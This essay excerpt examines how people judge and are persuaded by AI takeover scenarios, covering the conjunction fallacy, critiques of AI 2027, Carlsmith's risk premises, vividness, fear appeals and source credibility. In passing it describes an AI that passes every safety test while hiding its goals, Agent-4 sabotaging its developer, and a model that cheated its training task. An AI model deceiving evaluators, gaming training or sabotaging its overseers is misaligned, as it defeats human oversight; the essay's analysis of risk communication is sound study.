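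Unpacking an event into specific cases doesn't always raise its judged probability. Sloman, Rottenstreich and colleagues found in *Typical versus atypical unpacking and superadditive probability judgment* that naming typical cases made no difference and naming atypical ones lowered the estimate. In a related experiment, students thought "death from a natural cause" more likely than "death from asthma, the flu, or some other natural cause". This matters for AI risk because listeners differ in what they find typical. A biosecurity official may see an engineered virus as the obvious example, while a machine learning researcher may find it far-fetched. The researcher could therefore judge the risk more likely when it is described in general terms.

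Imagining an outcome can also make it seem more likely. Before the 1976 US presidential election, Carroll (1978), in *The Effect of Imagining an Event on Expectations for the Event*, had 97 undergraduates imagine either Jimmy Carter or Gerald Ford winning. According to OpenJDM's *The Availability Heuristic*, Carroll's experiments showed that imagining an event was enough to make people judge it more likely. Hirt and Markman describe the same result as consistent across studies in which people imagined or explained a hypothetical outcome. One explanation is that people temporarily treat the outcome as true and consider how well it fits what they know, while neglecting the alternatives.

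Hirt and Markman also found that having people explain a second plausible outcome partly remedies the problem. *AI 2027* has two endings, but AI systems become superhuman within a few years in both, so neither leads readers to imagine the stall in progress that some sceptics expect.

### Marcus's objection to AI 2027

In *The “AI 2027” Scenario*, the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus used these ideas to criticize the best-known takeover story. He thought it was masterful at making a nightmare vivid, but called it "a house of improbable longshots". He added in passing that it reminded him of Linda, because people love concrete scenarios but are not good at estimating probabilities from them. He then supposed that the story needs eight independent developments, each with a 5% chance. The probability of all eight would be 0.05⁸, or about 4 in 100 billion.

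Yudkowsky, who is among the people most worried about AI, had given a similar warning. In his essay *Conjunction Fallacy*, which discusses the Poland experiment, he asked readers how many details their favourite futurist adds to a prediction.

Marcus's point about readers is well supported, but his arithmetic is much weaker. He assumed for simplicity that the steps in *AI 2027* are independent, and they are far from it. A company whose AI codes better than any human is much more likely to build one that does research better than any human. If each of the eight steps has a 50% chance given the earlier ones, the whole story has a 0.4% chance, and at 80% per step it has a 17% chance. Marcus would reject both per-step chances as far too high, but that is a disagreement about the individual steps, and multiplying them adds nothing to it.

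He also conflated a step happening late with a step not happening at all. He wrote that if good AI research agents arrive late, everything after them moves back, but also that the whole scenario fails if any single step doesn't happen. The first description fits most of the technical steps better. When the forecasters behind the story judged that events were running somewhat behind it, they were describing delays, and a takeover could still happen three years late.

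Marcus's near-zero figure was for one particular ending, in which AI systems replace humanity with domesticated, human-like creatures within a decade. He is surely right that this exact ending is very improbable. But by the conjunction rule, if its probability is one in a billion, the probability that AI systems take over by some route is at least that high. It could be 1% or 50%. Marcus did not claim otherwise. He agreed that the world is unprepared for superhuman AI, and he would not rule out its arrival within ten years.

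### One path or many

Defenders of takeover stories usually reply that the story was only meant to show that a path to takeover exists. Tversky and Kahneman thought scenarios could establish that an outcome is feasible, but they objected to using them as the main tool for estimating probabilities.

But a story shows that a path exists only if every step in it could happen. Marcus complained that *AI 2027* moves from Agent-1 to Agent-5 without a real account of how anyone builds them, which is a better objection than the one based on multiplying probabilities. If a story depends on a breakthrough that nobody can describe, readers learn what would follow from the breakthrough but get no new reason to think it is possible.

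Defenders also point out that many improbable paths can add up to a probable outcome. If there are ten independent routes to catastrophe and each has a 5% chance, the chance that at least one of them happens is

1 − 0.95¹⁰ ≈ 0.40.

The routes people list for AI are unlikely to be independent, because a virus, a cyberattack and a slow political takeover all require a highly capable system with goals its developers did not intend. Suppose there is a 10% chance that such a system comes to exist, and that each of ten routes would then have a 50% chance of working. Each route still has a 5% chance overall, but the chance that at least one works is now 0.1 × (1 − 0.5¹⁰), or just under 10%, because none of them can work if the system never exists.

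The many-paths reply therefore works against a sceptic who says that people could block the virus, but not against one who thinks ordinary training will keep AI systems under control. All the paths depend on that training failing, and adding more paths doesn't make that failure more likely.

### Losing to a chess engine

A different reply is that one can predict an outcome without predicting the steps that lead to it. Yudkowsky made this point in 2008 with the example of an amateur playing chess against Garry Kasparov. The amateur cannot predict Kasparov's moves, because anyone who could would play as well as Kasparov, but the amateur can be confident of losing.

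Chess ratings make this exact. A player rated D points below an opponent can expect to score

1 / (1 + 10^(D/400))

points per game, counting a draw as half a point. If a club player has a rating of 1,600 and an engine has one of 3,600, the club player can expect about one point in 100,000 games. If someone asked the club player to name the move that would lose the game, and concluded from the silence that the game was safe, they would be making a mistake. Sceptics who ask exactly how an AI would defeat humanity sometimes make the same one.

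But the confidence comes from a huge record of games played from equal positions under fixed rules, and no such record exists for conflicts between AI systems and humanity. The starting position is also unequal, because people control the power stations and the computers on which the AI runs. A club player who starts with an extra queen has a far better chance. The analogy shows that the lack of a detailed story is weak evidence of safety, but not that an AI would be the stronger side or would want a conflict, which are the claims the sceptic doubts.

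### Multiplying the premises of the general argument

Leaving out the story does not remove the conjunction rule, because the general argument also has several premises that must all hold. In 2021 Joe Carlsmith, whose essay on power-seeking AI lies behind much of that argument, put a probability on each of six premises about the period up to 2070, assuming in each case that the earlier ones are true:

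1. It becomes possible and affordable to build AI systems that are highly capable, make plans and understand their strategic position: 65%.
2. There are strong incentives to build and deploy them: 80%.
3. It is much harder to build systems that don't seek power in unintended ways than attractive-looking ones that do: 40%.
4. Some deployed systems seek power in ways that do more than a trillion dollars of damage: 65%.
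5. This grows until humanity has permanently lost power: 40%.
6. That loss is an existential catastrophe: 95%.

The product is about 5%. Carlsmith later raised the overall estimate to more than 10%.

In what Yudkowsky calls the multiple-stage fallacy, someone divides an event into many stages, gives each a moderate probability, and multiplies them to get a small number that depends more on the method than on the event. In August 2015, the statistician Nate Silver listed six stages that Donald Trump would have to survive to become the Republican presidential candidate. He gave Trump a 50% chance at each, and so about a 2% chance overall. Trump's nomination doesn't prove that forecast wrong, but surviving the first four stages would have shown that he was a stronger candidate than Silver had assumed, so his chance at the fifth should have been higher than 50%.

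Multiplying separate estimates for each step can greatly understate the probability of the whole story. Suppose someone thinks two worlds are equally likely, one where each of six steps has a 90% chance and one where each has a 30% chance. They should give any single step a 60% chance, and multiplying six of these estimates gives under 5%. But the correct probability that all six steps happen is the average of 0.9⁶ and 0.3⁶, which is about 27%. The multiplication ignores the fact that each step that happens is evidence that they live in the first world.

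Carlsmith made each probability conditional on the earlier premises, which formally avoids this mistake. The criticism is that people cannot condition correctly in their heads, are reluctant to write 97% even where they should, and forget routes that skip a premise. Nate Soares, who works with Yudkowsky, has argued that the structure is also backwards, because survival needs many things to go right and catastrophe follows if any of them fails. If survival needed six things, each with an 80% chance, the probability of catastrophe would be 74%.

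That calculation can be abused in the same way as Marcus's, since anyone can make survival look unlikely by dividing it into enough stages. Neither side can win the dispute by choosing which outcome to divide. When reviewers filled in their own numbers for Carlsmith's exercise, their totals ranged from far below 1% to more than 75%. The exercise is useful because it lists each number separately, which shows where two people disagree. A takeover story rarely shows this, because a reader who rejects it may be rejecting the premise about goals, the date or the drones.

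### Testing a policy with a story

Some uses of a scenario barely depend on its probability. The AI Futures Project, which produced *AI 2027*, challenges people who propose policies to test them through what it calls scenario scrutiny. They write out, step by step, a future in which the policy is in force and look for where the policy fails. One check is whether each major actor behaves roughly as its incentives suggest. If a plan works only when a president or a rival government acts against its own interests, that counts against the plan, though an argument that the actor would behave that way can overcome the objection.

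The sample pitch does badly under this kind of scrutiny. In its detailed version, the dangerous successor "passes every safety test", so the tests that the speaker wants Congress to require would not have helped. *AI 2027* reveals a second gap. Agent-4 carries out its sabotage inside the company that built it, so a law that covers only systems on sale would apply too late. Both gaps exist whether or not the virus is realistic. An advocate who noticed them could ask for tests before internal use and for some way to catch a system that behaves well only during tests.

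Readers of the AI Futures Project's blog raised two good objections. First, leaders act on whims and insults as well as incentives, so a plan can work in a scenario with rational governments even if real ones would wreck it. Second, the writer of every scenario decides, often without saying so, who has the authority to pause a project or enforce an agreement, and a writer who wants the plan to work can simply give someone that authority. Lifland's team instead admitted that it could not make the geopolitics of a longer slowdown believable, which is more useful than a happy ending would have been.

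### What a detailed story can support

One good case is enough to show that something is possible or that a policy has a gap. A takeover story whose steps hold up can therefore support "this could happen" and "your safety tests would miss this". It can also give listeners good reason to raise their estimate of the general risk if they had overlooked a whole class of routes to takeover.

A detailed story cannot support the claim "this will probably happen" or "this will happen by 2027". Those claims need evidence about how likely the steps are and about all the futures the writer left out. The story also cannot show that training produces goals nobody intended, because the writer had to assume that for the plot to begin.

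An advocate can make this difference clearer by asking about the general claim before the specific one. In the heart attack problem, 65% of students broke the conjunction rule. That fell to 31% when they first estimated how many of the men were over 55, and to 11% when they also used counts instead of percentages. For AI, an advocate might ask, "Out of 100 futures in which companies build such systems, in how many do people lose control by any route? In how many of those is there a virus?" Nobody seems to have tested this wording on a sceptic. But someone who answers "five" and then "none" has rejected the virus story while still putting the risk of losing control at 5%.

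## What vivid detail, stories and fear change in an audience

In *Stalking the Elusive "Vividness" Effect* (1982), Taylor and Thompson reviewed the laboratory experiments on whether vivid messages persuade people better than dry ones, and concluded that the effect was "weak if existent at all". Psychologists had expected vivid messages to work better, and campaigners often tell takeover stories because they expect the same.

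Collins and colleagues (1988) may have found why vivid messages seem more persuasive than they are. In two experiments, people rated vivid messages as more persuasive than dull ones, but the vivid messages did no more to change their attitudes. A campaigner who asks friends whether a takeover story was powerful will therefore learn little about whether it changed their minds.

### The size of the effect

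Researchers have made messages vivid with photographs, concrete words, sound effects and personal testimony. *Revealing the elusive effects of vividness* (Blondé and Girandola, 2016) pooled 43 experiments that compared vivid messages with duller ones, with 7,575 participants in total. On average, the vivid messages had a greater effect on people's attitudes (d = 0.31) and intentions (d = 0.39).

These averages probably overstate the effect. When Blondé and Girandola removed the outliers, the averages fell to 0.17 and 0.22, little more than half their original size. The effect was still distinguishable from zero, and they describe their findings as unchanged. The small studies also tended to report large effects, which can happen when journals reject small studies that find no effect. A formal test for this bias narrowly missed statistical significance, and Blondé and Girandola judged the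 bias unlikely.

About one in five of the effects on attitudes were negative, meaning that the less vivid message did better. Vividness also helped more with positive topics, such as a product worth buying, than with negative ones, such as a disease, which is discouraging for anyone who wants to warn about extinction. It is unclear how far the results apply to AI risk, since 34 of the 37 experiments that measured attitudes were about health or consumer products.

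### When vivid detail distracts

Taylor and Thompson had suggested that laboratory studies hide the effect of vividness because participants know they are supposed to pay attention, so a vivid message cannot attract more of it. Frey and Eagly (1993) tested this in *Vividness can undermine the persuasiveness of messages*, but found that when people heard a message seemingly by accident, the vivid version was less memorable and less persuasive than the plain one. When the researchers told people to pay attention, vividness made no difference. Frey and Eagly concluded that colourful language and examples had interfered with the message's meaning.

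One of their messages argued that airlines should not publicise terrorist threats, and the vivid version said that publicity would give "these foaming martyrs" what they wanted. Smith and Shaffer, in *Vividness Can Undermine or Enhance Message Processing*, pointed out that readers who picture a foaming martyr probably want to be told about the threat. They proposed that vivid images help a message when they fit its point and can hurt it when they don't.

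In the first experiment, 45 students each read one of three versions of health advice. On alcohol, the plain version said that drinking slows people's reactions and makes accidents more likely. The second added an image that fitted the point, "bloody, bone-crushing accidents". The third said that reactions slow "to a snail's pace", an image that has little to do with accidents. Students later recalled about 6.5 arguments from the version with fitting images and about 4.2 from each of the others.

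The second experiment gave 288 students a message against publicising terrorist threats, with either strong or weak arguments. One weak argument was that panicked passengers might be sick on the airport carpet. The fitting image was "a zit-faced Bozo" making prank calls, and the distracting version used the martyrs again. If people are thinking about a message, strong arguments should persuade them much more than weak ones. On a nine-point scale, the gap between strong and weak arguments was 2.6 points with fitting images, 2.1 with no images and 1.2 with distracting ones. The images seemed to matter only for students who don't particularly enjoy thinking. The others responded to the quality of the arguments regardless of the wording, although the difference between the two groups of students was not quite statistically significant.

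Blondé and Girandola looked for the same pattern across the 43 experiments they analyzed and did not find it. Their test was weak because it compared studies that also differed in topic and method. When a study had more than two versions, they used only the least and most vivid, so they seem to have left out the distracting version in Smith and Shaffer's experiment. The idea that images should fit the argument is plausible, but it rests on a few experiments with students.

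If that is right, the most vivid detail in the detailed version of the sample pitch, the engineered virus, illustrates the wrong claim. The claim that needs support is that an AI system could have goals nobody intended and conceal them. A listener who pictures the virus may start thinking about laboratories and vaccines and decide that Congress should regulate those instead of AI. The model that wrote "let's hack" before cheating on its training task is a much better image because it shows an AI system pursuing a goal nobody intended.

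Images also bring to mind things the speaker never mentioned. In *Examining the Vividness Controversy*, Kisielius and Sternthal (1986) proposed that vividness research has had mixed results because vividness makes people think of more related information, which can support or undermine the message. When someone describes robots overpowering people, listeners are likely to think largely of films. That may make the danger easier to imagine, or make it seem like fiction.

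### Listeners who would rather not believe it

Smith and Shaffer's results suggest that vivid wording doesn't help persuade careful listeners, who would include many sceptical experts. An experiment on investors gives some reason to doubt this. Hales, Kuang and Venkataraman (2011), in *Who Believes the Hype?*, asked 72 MBA students to forecast a real company's earnings growth and rewarded them for accuracy. Half also stood to gain if growth beat the analysts' forecasts, and the other half if it fell short. Everyone saw the same accounts and good news about the company, but some read the news in vivid language, in which sales "jumped" instead of "increased".

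The students who wanted the company to do well forecast growth of about 6.5% whichever wording they read. Those who wanted it to do badly forecast 3.1% after the plain news and 6.3% after the vivid news. In a second experiment, with mostly bad news, vivid wording affected only the people who wanted the company to do well. Hales and colleagues' explanation is that people accept welcome news without much thought but examine unwelcome news in detail, so only those who dislike the news notice how it is worded.

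An AI researcher whose career depends on rapid progress is in a similar position to an investor betting against the company, so the finding could mean that vivid warnings work best on the people least inclined to believe them. But each group had only 18 students, and forecasts were about twice as spread out among those who read unwelcome news in vivid language as among those who read it in plain language. A few very high forecasts may therefore account for much of the difference. The students also had little reason to doubt that sales had gone up, and Hales and colleagues assumed in their predictions that the news was not demonstrably wrong. The result therefore applies more to descriptions of real incidents than to takeover stories, where a sceptic can dispute the events themselves.

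These MBA students, who averaged about four years of work experience, are closer to experts than most participants in vividness research. About 81% of the experiments that Blondé and Girandola pooled used students, and no participants in the others are listed as specialists in the subject of the message. The doctors who gave higher probabilities to longer lists of diagnoses show that detail can affect experts' estimates, but nobody was trying to persuade those doctors.

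### Being absorbed in a story

A story can affect people in a way that a single image doesn't, because they become absorbed in it. Green and Brock (2000), in *The Role of Transportation in the Persuasiveness of Public Narratives*, call this absorption "transportation". A transported reader's attention, feelings and mental images are focused on the story's events. They measured transportation by asking readers how much they agreed with 15 statements, such as "I was mentally involved in the narrative while reading it".

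In three of four experiments, people read a true story about a psychiatric patient who stabs a girl to death in a shopping mall. The more absorbed readers were, the more their beliefs fitted the story, for instance about how much freedom psychiatric patients should have. In one experiment with 69 readers, the more absorbed ones also found fewer false notes in the text. Labelling the story as fact or fiction made little difference.

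These correlations could arise because people who already agree with a story find it more absorbing. Green and Brock therefore used reading instructions to make some of the 258 people in their last experiment less absorbed. Those readers held beliefs that matched the story less strongly.

They suggest several reasons why absorption persuades people. Readers of an argument compare it with what they already know, but absorbed readers are less able to do this and less willing to stop and try, so they raise fewer objections. A story can also seem more like personal experience than an argument does, and readers may adopt the views of characters they like. None of this depends on whether the events are typical, so a story about a single murder can persuade readers even though one case is almost no evidence of how dangerous psychiatric patients are.

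Absorption can also break down. Green and Appel (2024), in *Narrative Transportation*, describe it as varying over a story and peaking at the suspenseful points. They think readers whose own experience contradicts the story may become critical and stop being absorbed. But Green (2004), in *Transportation Into Narrative Worlds*, found that readers with relevant knowledge, such as familiarity with American fraternities or having gay friends or relatives, were more absorbed in a story on those themes, as were readers who found the story realistic. A machine learning researcher might therefore enjoy the scenes inside the AI company in *AI 2027*, then lose patience at the first training method that sounds wrong.

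Green and Appel cite a definition of narrative that requires characters, events that unfold over time, and causes that connect them. *AI 2027* has a detailed timeline and many causes, but its main characters are a company, a committee and a series of numbered AI systems. The takeover story in the sample pitch is four sentences long and has no people in it, so it is unlikely to absorb anyone. Research on vivid arguments is probably a better guide to its effects than research on narratives.

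A story can still influence readers after they learn it was false. Andy Luttrell, who interviewed Green for the podcast *Opinion Science*, lists a 2011 study by Green and Donahue in which readers kept the beliefs they had taken from such a story but thought less of a writer who had deceived them. Readers may react the same way if they feel misled by a forecast that turns out to be wrong, even though such a forecast is not a deception.

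### Stories against statistics

Stories persuade people, but the alternative to a story is usually some other kind of evidence. Braddock and Dillard (2016) pooled studies that compared people who had read, heard or watched a story with people who had not. Stories shifted beliefs, attitudes and intentions by r = 0.17 to 0.19, equivalent to a d of a little under 0.4. The average for behaviour was r = 0.23, from only five studies. These figures show that a story is more persuasive than no story, but not whether it is more persuasive than other evidence.

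Many psychologists believe that stories also persuade better than statistics. In an early manuscript on the subject, Freling (2014) wrote that anecdotes often overwhelm statistical information, even when the statistics are more reliable. The largest effect in Blondé and Girandola's meta-analysis, a d of 2.22, comes from a Dutch experiment in which personal testimony about a health risk changed people's intentions far more than statistics did. But an effect that large is a good reason to look at other studies before relying on it.

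Direct comparisons of stories and statistics are much more mixed. Zebregs and colleagues (2015) pooled 15 studies on health and found that statistics had more influence on beliefs and attitudes, while stories had more influence on intentions. They attribute this to beliefs depending more on facts, and intentions more on feelings. In their meta-analysis, *When Poignant Stories Outweigh Cold Hard Facts*, Freling and colleagues (2020) found that the better choice depended on how emotionally involved people were. Stories did better when the threat was severe, the issue was health, or people were deciding for themselves, and statistics did better otherwise.

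AI risk is hard to place. Human extinction is a severe threat, but many listeners find it too remote to be upsetting. Members of Congress are also mostly deciding for other people, which by this account should make statistics more effective. If Zebregs and colleagues are right, an advocate might do best to use evidence to argue that the risk is real and a story to ask for a vote. Nobody seems to have tested that combination on legislators.

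AI takeover also has no equivalent of the statistics in these studies. A health campaign can report how many smokers get lung cancer, but there are no past cases of superhuman AI from which to calculate a rate of takeover. The nearest substitutes are surveys of expert opinion and measurements of how current systems behave. A typical health story describes something that has already happened to one person, whereas a takeover story describes something that hasn't happened and would affect everyone. The closest match to a patient's testimony would be an engineer's account of a model that misbehaved.

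### Detail as a sign of truth

Concrete language can make a claim more believable even without a story. In *Truth From Language and Truth From Fit*, Hansen and Wänke (2010) had people judge statements with the same meaning but more concrete or more abstract wording. People judged the concrete versions more likely to be true, and the researchers' best explanation was that they seemed more vivid.

Irrelevant details can have a similar effect. Bell and Loftus (1989), in *Trivial Persuasion in the Courtroom*, gave mock jurors a summary of a trial for robbery and murder. In some versions, a witness named particular items from the shop; in others, the witness mentioned only "a few store items". The items had no bearing on who committed the crime, but the extra detail affected the jurors' judgements of guilt, especially when an opposing witness could not remember such details. Jurors seemed to assume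 that someone who remembered small details had also had a good look at the culprit.

That is a reasonable assumption about a witness. People who were present usually know more small facts than people who were not, so detail is some evidence of knowledge, although a liar can invent it. The assumption makes no sense for a forecast, because nobody has witnessed the events it describes. When *AI 2027* has a committee vote 6–4 to carry on with Agent-4, the exact count makes the scene feel like a report, but it could just as easily have been 7–3 and is no evidence of whether such a vote will happen.

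Detail that makes a witness look observant can make a forecaster look overconfident, particularly to readers who know how often technical plans change. The experiments on testimony can't show whether detail more often helps or hurts a forecaster, because their jurors had no reason to ask how the witness could know. An advocate can avoid the problem by using small details only for things someone observed. For example, the exact words that a model wrote before it cheated are real evidence, and they also have whatever advantage concrete language brings.

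### Fear and something to do about it

Fear differs from vividness, although takeover stories usually contain both. A fear appeal tells people that something bad will happen to them unless they act. *Appealing to Fear* (Tannenbaum et al., 2015) pooled results from 248 samples with more than 27,000 people, comparing those who received a fear appeal with those who received no message or a less frightening one. The fear appeals had a small but fairly reliable effect on attitudes, intentions and behaviour (d = 0.29). The study found no conditions in which they backfired on average.

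The effect was roughly twice as large when the message also told people that they could do what it recommended and that doing so would work. Psychologists call these beliefs self-efficacy and response efficacy. A smoker may doubt that they can quit even if they are sure that quitting prevents cancer. A voter may find it easy to sign a petition about AI but doubt that it will achieve anything.

According to Kim Witte's extended parallel process model, published in 1992, people who hear about a threat judge how serious it is and whether they can do anything about it. When the threat seems serious, they try to control the danger if a remedy seems workable. If nothing seems possible, they try to control their fear instead, by avoiding the subject, denying the threat or deciding that the speaker is manipulating them. For AI risk, the last response would be especially harmful because it turns a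 frightened listener into a sceptic.

The evidence for that part of the theory is mixed. Witte and Allen pooled earlier experiments in 2000 and found that strong fear appeals with weak remedies produced the most defensive reactions. Tannenbaum and colleagues found that fear appeals without a statement about efficacy still had a small positive effect. Both could be right, since some people may become defensive even if the average response moves in the intended direction. A warning without a remedy is therefore more likely to have little effect than to backfire, at least in the short messages that most of these studies used.

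A good remedy also tells people exactly what to do. Leventhal, Singer and Jones (1965) gave Yale seniors either a more frightening or a less frightening booklet about tetanus. Some also got a campus map showing the health centre, though they presumably knew where it was, and suggestions for fitting a visit into their week. The more frightening booklet increased students' stated intention to get vaccinated but did not clearly make them more likely to do it. About 28% of those who got the map and suggestions had the injection, compared with about 3% of those who got only a booklet.

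Most research on fear appeals is about people protecting their own health, such as by getting a vaccine or wearing a seat belt. An ordinary listener has no comparable way to protect themselves from an AI takeover. A legislator can at least introduce a bill or question a company at a hearing, so a frightening message may suit legislators better than the general public. Tannenbaum and colleagues also found larger effects for one-time actions, and a vote is closer to that than to quitting smoking.

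The sample pitch asks for an action that a member of Congress can take. But in the detailed version, the AI system passes the tests that the speaker is asking for, so a listener frightened by the story has just heard that the remedy fails. The speaker needs to ask for tests that would have caught the system in the story, provided there is some evidence that such tests can work. To be as specific as the campus map, the request should also name the bill and say when the committee will vote on it.

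## Who makes the claim, and when the audience learns it

The sample pitch has no speaker yet, and a member of Congress might react differently to the same words from a Nobel laureate, a company head, a campaigner or someone who had just resigned from an AI company. Source credibility is how expert and trustworthy the audience judges the speaker to be. A company's chief scientist may know more about its models than anyone else but have reasons not to be fully honest, while a worried parent may be honest but know very little about them.

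### A physicist and Pravda

For *The Influence of Source Credibility on Communication Effectiveness* (1951), Hovland and Weiss had Yale students read articles on four topics, each with its source named at the end. The same article carried a trusted name for some students and a distrusted one for others. One article, on whether a practical atomic submarine could be built yet, was attributed either to the physicist Robert Oppenheimer, rated trustworthy by 94% of the students, or to the Soviet newspaper *Pravda*, rated trustworthy by 1%.

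Articles from trusted sources changed opinions in the intended direction in a net 23% of cases, compared with 7% for distrusted sources. Students learned the facts equally well from both, so they understood the distrusted articles but were less willing to believe them. The gap varied a lot by topic. On submarines, the net change was 36% for the trusted source and 0% for the distrusted one, but on the future of cinemas, a gossip columnist was slightly more persuasive than *Fortune* magazine. Some of this variation may be chance, because the main analysis covered only 61 students. The study also had no neutral source, so it can't show how much of the gap came from trust in sources like Oppenheimer and how much from distrust of sources like *Pravda*.

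*Perceived truth of statements and simulated social media postings* cites a meta-analysis by Kumkale and colleagues in which the source's credibility affected attitudes by d = 0.35 to 0.42 immediately after the message. That is larger than the effect of most choices about wording or order. The effect depended on how much people already knew and how strongly they already held their attitudes. A famous name therefore probably helps most with listeners who have no settled view of AI risk, and least with machine learning researchers, who can judge the arguments for themselves.

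### The sleep-advice experiment

Stephen Bochner and Chester Insko tested in 1966 how far a credible speaker can depart from common opinion. Students read an essay recommending an amount of sleep per night, from eight hours down to none. Some believed the author was Sir John Eccles, a Nobel Prize-winning physiologist, and others that he was the director of a local YMCA. The YMCA director changed opinions most when he recommended three hours, and lost influence below that. Eccles changed them most at one hour, and lost influence only at zero.

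The outline of the *Social Judgment Theory* chapter in the textbook *A First Look at Communication Theory* concludes that people are swayed until a message starts to seem "patently ridiculous", and that a credible speaker can shrink the range of claims they reject. The evidence for Eccles's limit is weaker than this suggests. Nemecek's *The Effect of Disconfirmation and Discrepancy on Attitude Change* (1985) points out that the drop at zero hours, though sharp, was apparently not statistically significant. The experiment therefore gives stronger evidence that an eminent expert can persuade people of more extreme claims than a YMCA director can, and weaker evidence that the expert eventually goes too far.

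A simple model explains why the peak would move. Huang, Fink and Cai (2021), in *Psychological Discrepancy in Message-Induced Belief Change*, compared four mathematical accounts in an experiment with 448 people. The best supported was one that Fink and colleagues had proposed in 1983, in which people average their old belief with the message but give the message less weight the further away it feels. In a simplified version, let s₀ be the listener's old position, s the position in the message and D the distance between them. Let w be the speaker's weight compared with the old belief, and c the rate at which the listener discounts distant claims. Then

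new position = (s₀ + w·e^(−cD)·s) / (1 + w·e^(−cD)).

A more extreme claim pulls the listener towards a more distant point, but pulls less hard. Suppose the listener starts at eight hours and c is 0.25. Give the YMCA director a weight of 1 and Eccles a weight of 4, numbers chosen here so that the peaks fall where Bochner and Insko found them. The model then predicts that the listener's opinion will fall by this many hours:

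| Recommended sleep | YMCA director | Eccles |
|---|---|---|
| 5 hours | 0.96 | 1.96 |
| 3 hours | 1.11 | 2.67 |
| 1 hour | 1.04 | 2.87 |
| 0 hours | 0.95 | 2.81 |

Eccles is more persuasive than the other speaker at every distance between the claim and the listener's view, and his most effective claim is more extreme. Neither speaker's influence drops suddenly as the claims become more extreme. In this model, an excessive claim persuades less than a more moderate one would but still moves the listener towards the speaker's position, whereas social judgement theory predicts that it can push committed opponents further away.

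How distant a claim feels also depends on what other positions the listener has in mind. Fink and colleagues found that an extreme message followed by a moderate one changed beliefs more than the reverse order. An advocate who asks a legislator to worry about a 5% risk of catastrophe may therefore benefit if the legislator has already heard someone else say that everyone will die.

The closest equivalent of Eccles in the AI debate is Geoffrey Hinton, who shared the 2024 Nobel Prize in Physics for work on neural networks. Hinton can probably talk about human extinction to people who would stop listening if a campaigner did. But Eccles was a physiologist writing about the body. A takeover story like *AI 2027* covers machine learning, lobbying, robotics, biological weapons and relations between the United States and China, and nobody is an expert on all of these. The general argument is much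 closer to a computer scientist's expertise, especially the point that developers cannot write a system's goals in directly.

### Naming the source first or last

When people learn who is speaking matters because they can then trust or discount each argument as they hear it. Greenberg and Miller found in 1966 that a source with low credibility was more persuasive when people learned who the source was only after the message. It is usually better to name a trusted source first. Some advocates do this by opening briefings for lawmakers by naming the people who signed the 2023 statement on extinction risk from AI.

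Tormala, Briñol and Petty (2007) found that a credible source can make a weak message less persuasive if people learn about the source after the message. When people learned about the source first, its credibility affected what they thought about the arguments, but when they learned about it afterwards, it affected how confident they were in the thoughts they had already had. If the arguments were weak, those thoughts were mostly objections. A sceptic who has spent ten minutes finding flaws in a takeover story, and then learns that a famous scientist endorses it, may conclude that there is no better argument for it.

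Waiting until the end of a meeting to disclose a distrusted affiliation is a bad plan for anyone who wants to meet the legislator again. Staff usually look up visitors beforehand, and a legislator who learns of the affiliation halfway through may reasonably wonder why the visitor didn't mention it earlier.

### When people forget who told them

Hovland and Weiss questioned their students again four weeks later. The net change for trusted sources had fallen from 23% to about 12%, while the change for distrusted sources had risen from 7% to about 14%. Researchers call this rise the sleeper effect, in which a message that people doubted because of its source becomes more persuasive over time. Hovland and Weiss thought the students still remembered much of the content but no longer connected it with the source. In 1953 Kelman and Hovland found that reminding people of the source restored the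 original difference.

The 1951 result is less secure than its fame suggests. The significance test covered the difference between trusted and distrusted sources, and people becoming less persuaded by a trusted source contributes to that difference as much as people becoming more persuaded by a distrusted one. Kumkale and Albarracín (2004), in *The Sleeper Effect in Persuasion*, pooled the later studies and found that people became more persuaded over time only if both the arguments and the reason to doubt them made a strong impression at first. The effect was stronger when people were able or motivated to think about the message, and when they learned of the reason for doubt after reading the message.

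A congressional aide who reads *AI 2027* closely, is impressed, and then hears that its authors are doomsayers would meet the conditions for a sleeper effect quite well. The effect requires a favorable first impression that can recover, so it wouldn't occur in an aide who found the story silly from the start. Hovland and Weiss also expected no sleeper effect when people associate a speaker so closely with a position that they think of the speaker whenever the subject comes up. That may be true of Eliezer Yudkowsky and human extinction. A lobbyist's claim that safety tests would cripple American companies can also gain force through the sleeper effect.

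### Speaking against one's own interest

Walster, Aronson and Abrahams (1966) attributed statements to either a convicted criminal or a prosecutor. Some argued for giving law enforcement more power and others for giving it less. As Nemecek recounts, both speakers were more persuasive and seemed more credible when they argued against their own interest. When both argued for stronger law enforcement, the criminal did slightly better than the prosecutor, but the difference was not significant.

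Eagly, Wood and Chaiken (1978) distinguished two reasons for discounting a speaker. The listener may think the speaker's background has given them a mistaken picture of the facts (knowledge bias), or that the speaker knows the facts but won't state them honestly (reporting bias). Participants all read the same speech by a mayoral candidate about a company's waste disposal, but the candidate's past affiliations and the audience's sympathies varied. The speech was more persuasive when it went against what readers expected from that candidate in front of that audience.

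Listeners can interpret the heads of AI companies who signed the 2023 statement in two ways. One is to see them as like the criminal who asks for stronger prosecutors, since they make money from AI and people may expect them to call it safe. A more cynical listener thinks the warning serves the speaker's interest and is close to advertising. A warning that a product could end civilisation also signals to investors that it is extremely powerful, and strict rules may be easier for a large company to bear than for a small rival. Both readings are consistent with the experiments, because the effect depends on what the listener thinks the speaker has to gain. If a company head asked for a specific rule that would delay the company's own next model, a cynic would find that harder to explain away than a signature.

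Warnings are harder to dismiss as marketing when they come from people who resigned in order to speak. Hinton left Google in 2023 and said he wanted to talk about the dangers of AI without having to consider the effect on the company. Daniel Kokotajlo, who led the work on *AI 2027*, refused to sign a non-disparagement agreement when he left OpenAI in 2024, although he expected to lose shares that made up most of his family's wealth. OpenAI later said it would not take the shares back.

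A costly resignation mainly counters the suspicion of reporting bias. It shows that the speaker believes the warning, but people have given up fortunes for mistaken beliefs. A sceptical researcher who thinks that former employees of AI companies absorbed exaggerated ideas from their colleagues is alleging knowledge bias, and only evidence about AI can address that. The resignation is also weaker evidence of sincerity if the speaker goes on to lead an organisation whose funding depends on the warning.

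An experiment by Priester and Petty, described in Petty, Fleming and colleagues (2002), suggests another limit. When a source took an unexpected position, readers trusted it more and examined its arguments less carefully. This was mostly true of people who don't particularly enjoy thinking, while the others examined the arguments whoever made them. An unlikely messenger may therefore persuade casual listeners with a weak argument, but probably won't persuade experts with it.

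### Confident speakers and their mistakes

Tenney and colleagues (2007) had mock jurors read testimony from two witnesses, one confident about everything and the other confident about some details but unsure about others. The jurors at first found the more confident witness more credible. Then they learned that both witnesses had made a mistake. The second witness had been unsure about the mistaken detail, and the jurors now found that witness more credible. They rewarded calibration, meaning confidence that matches accuracy.

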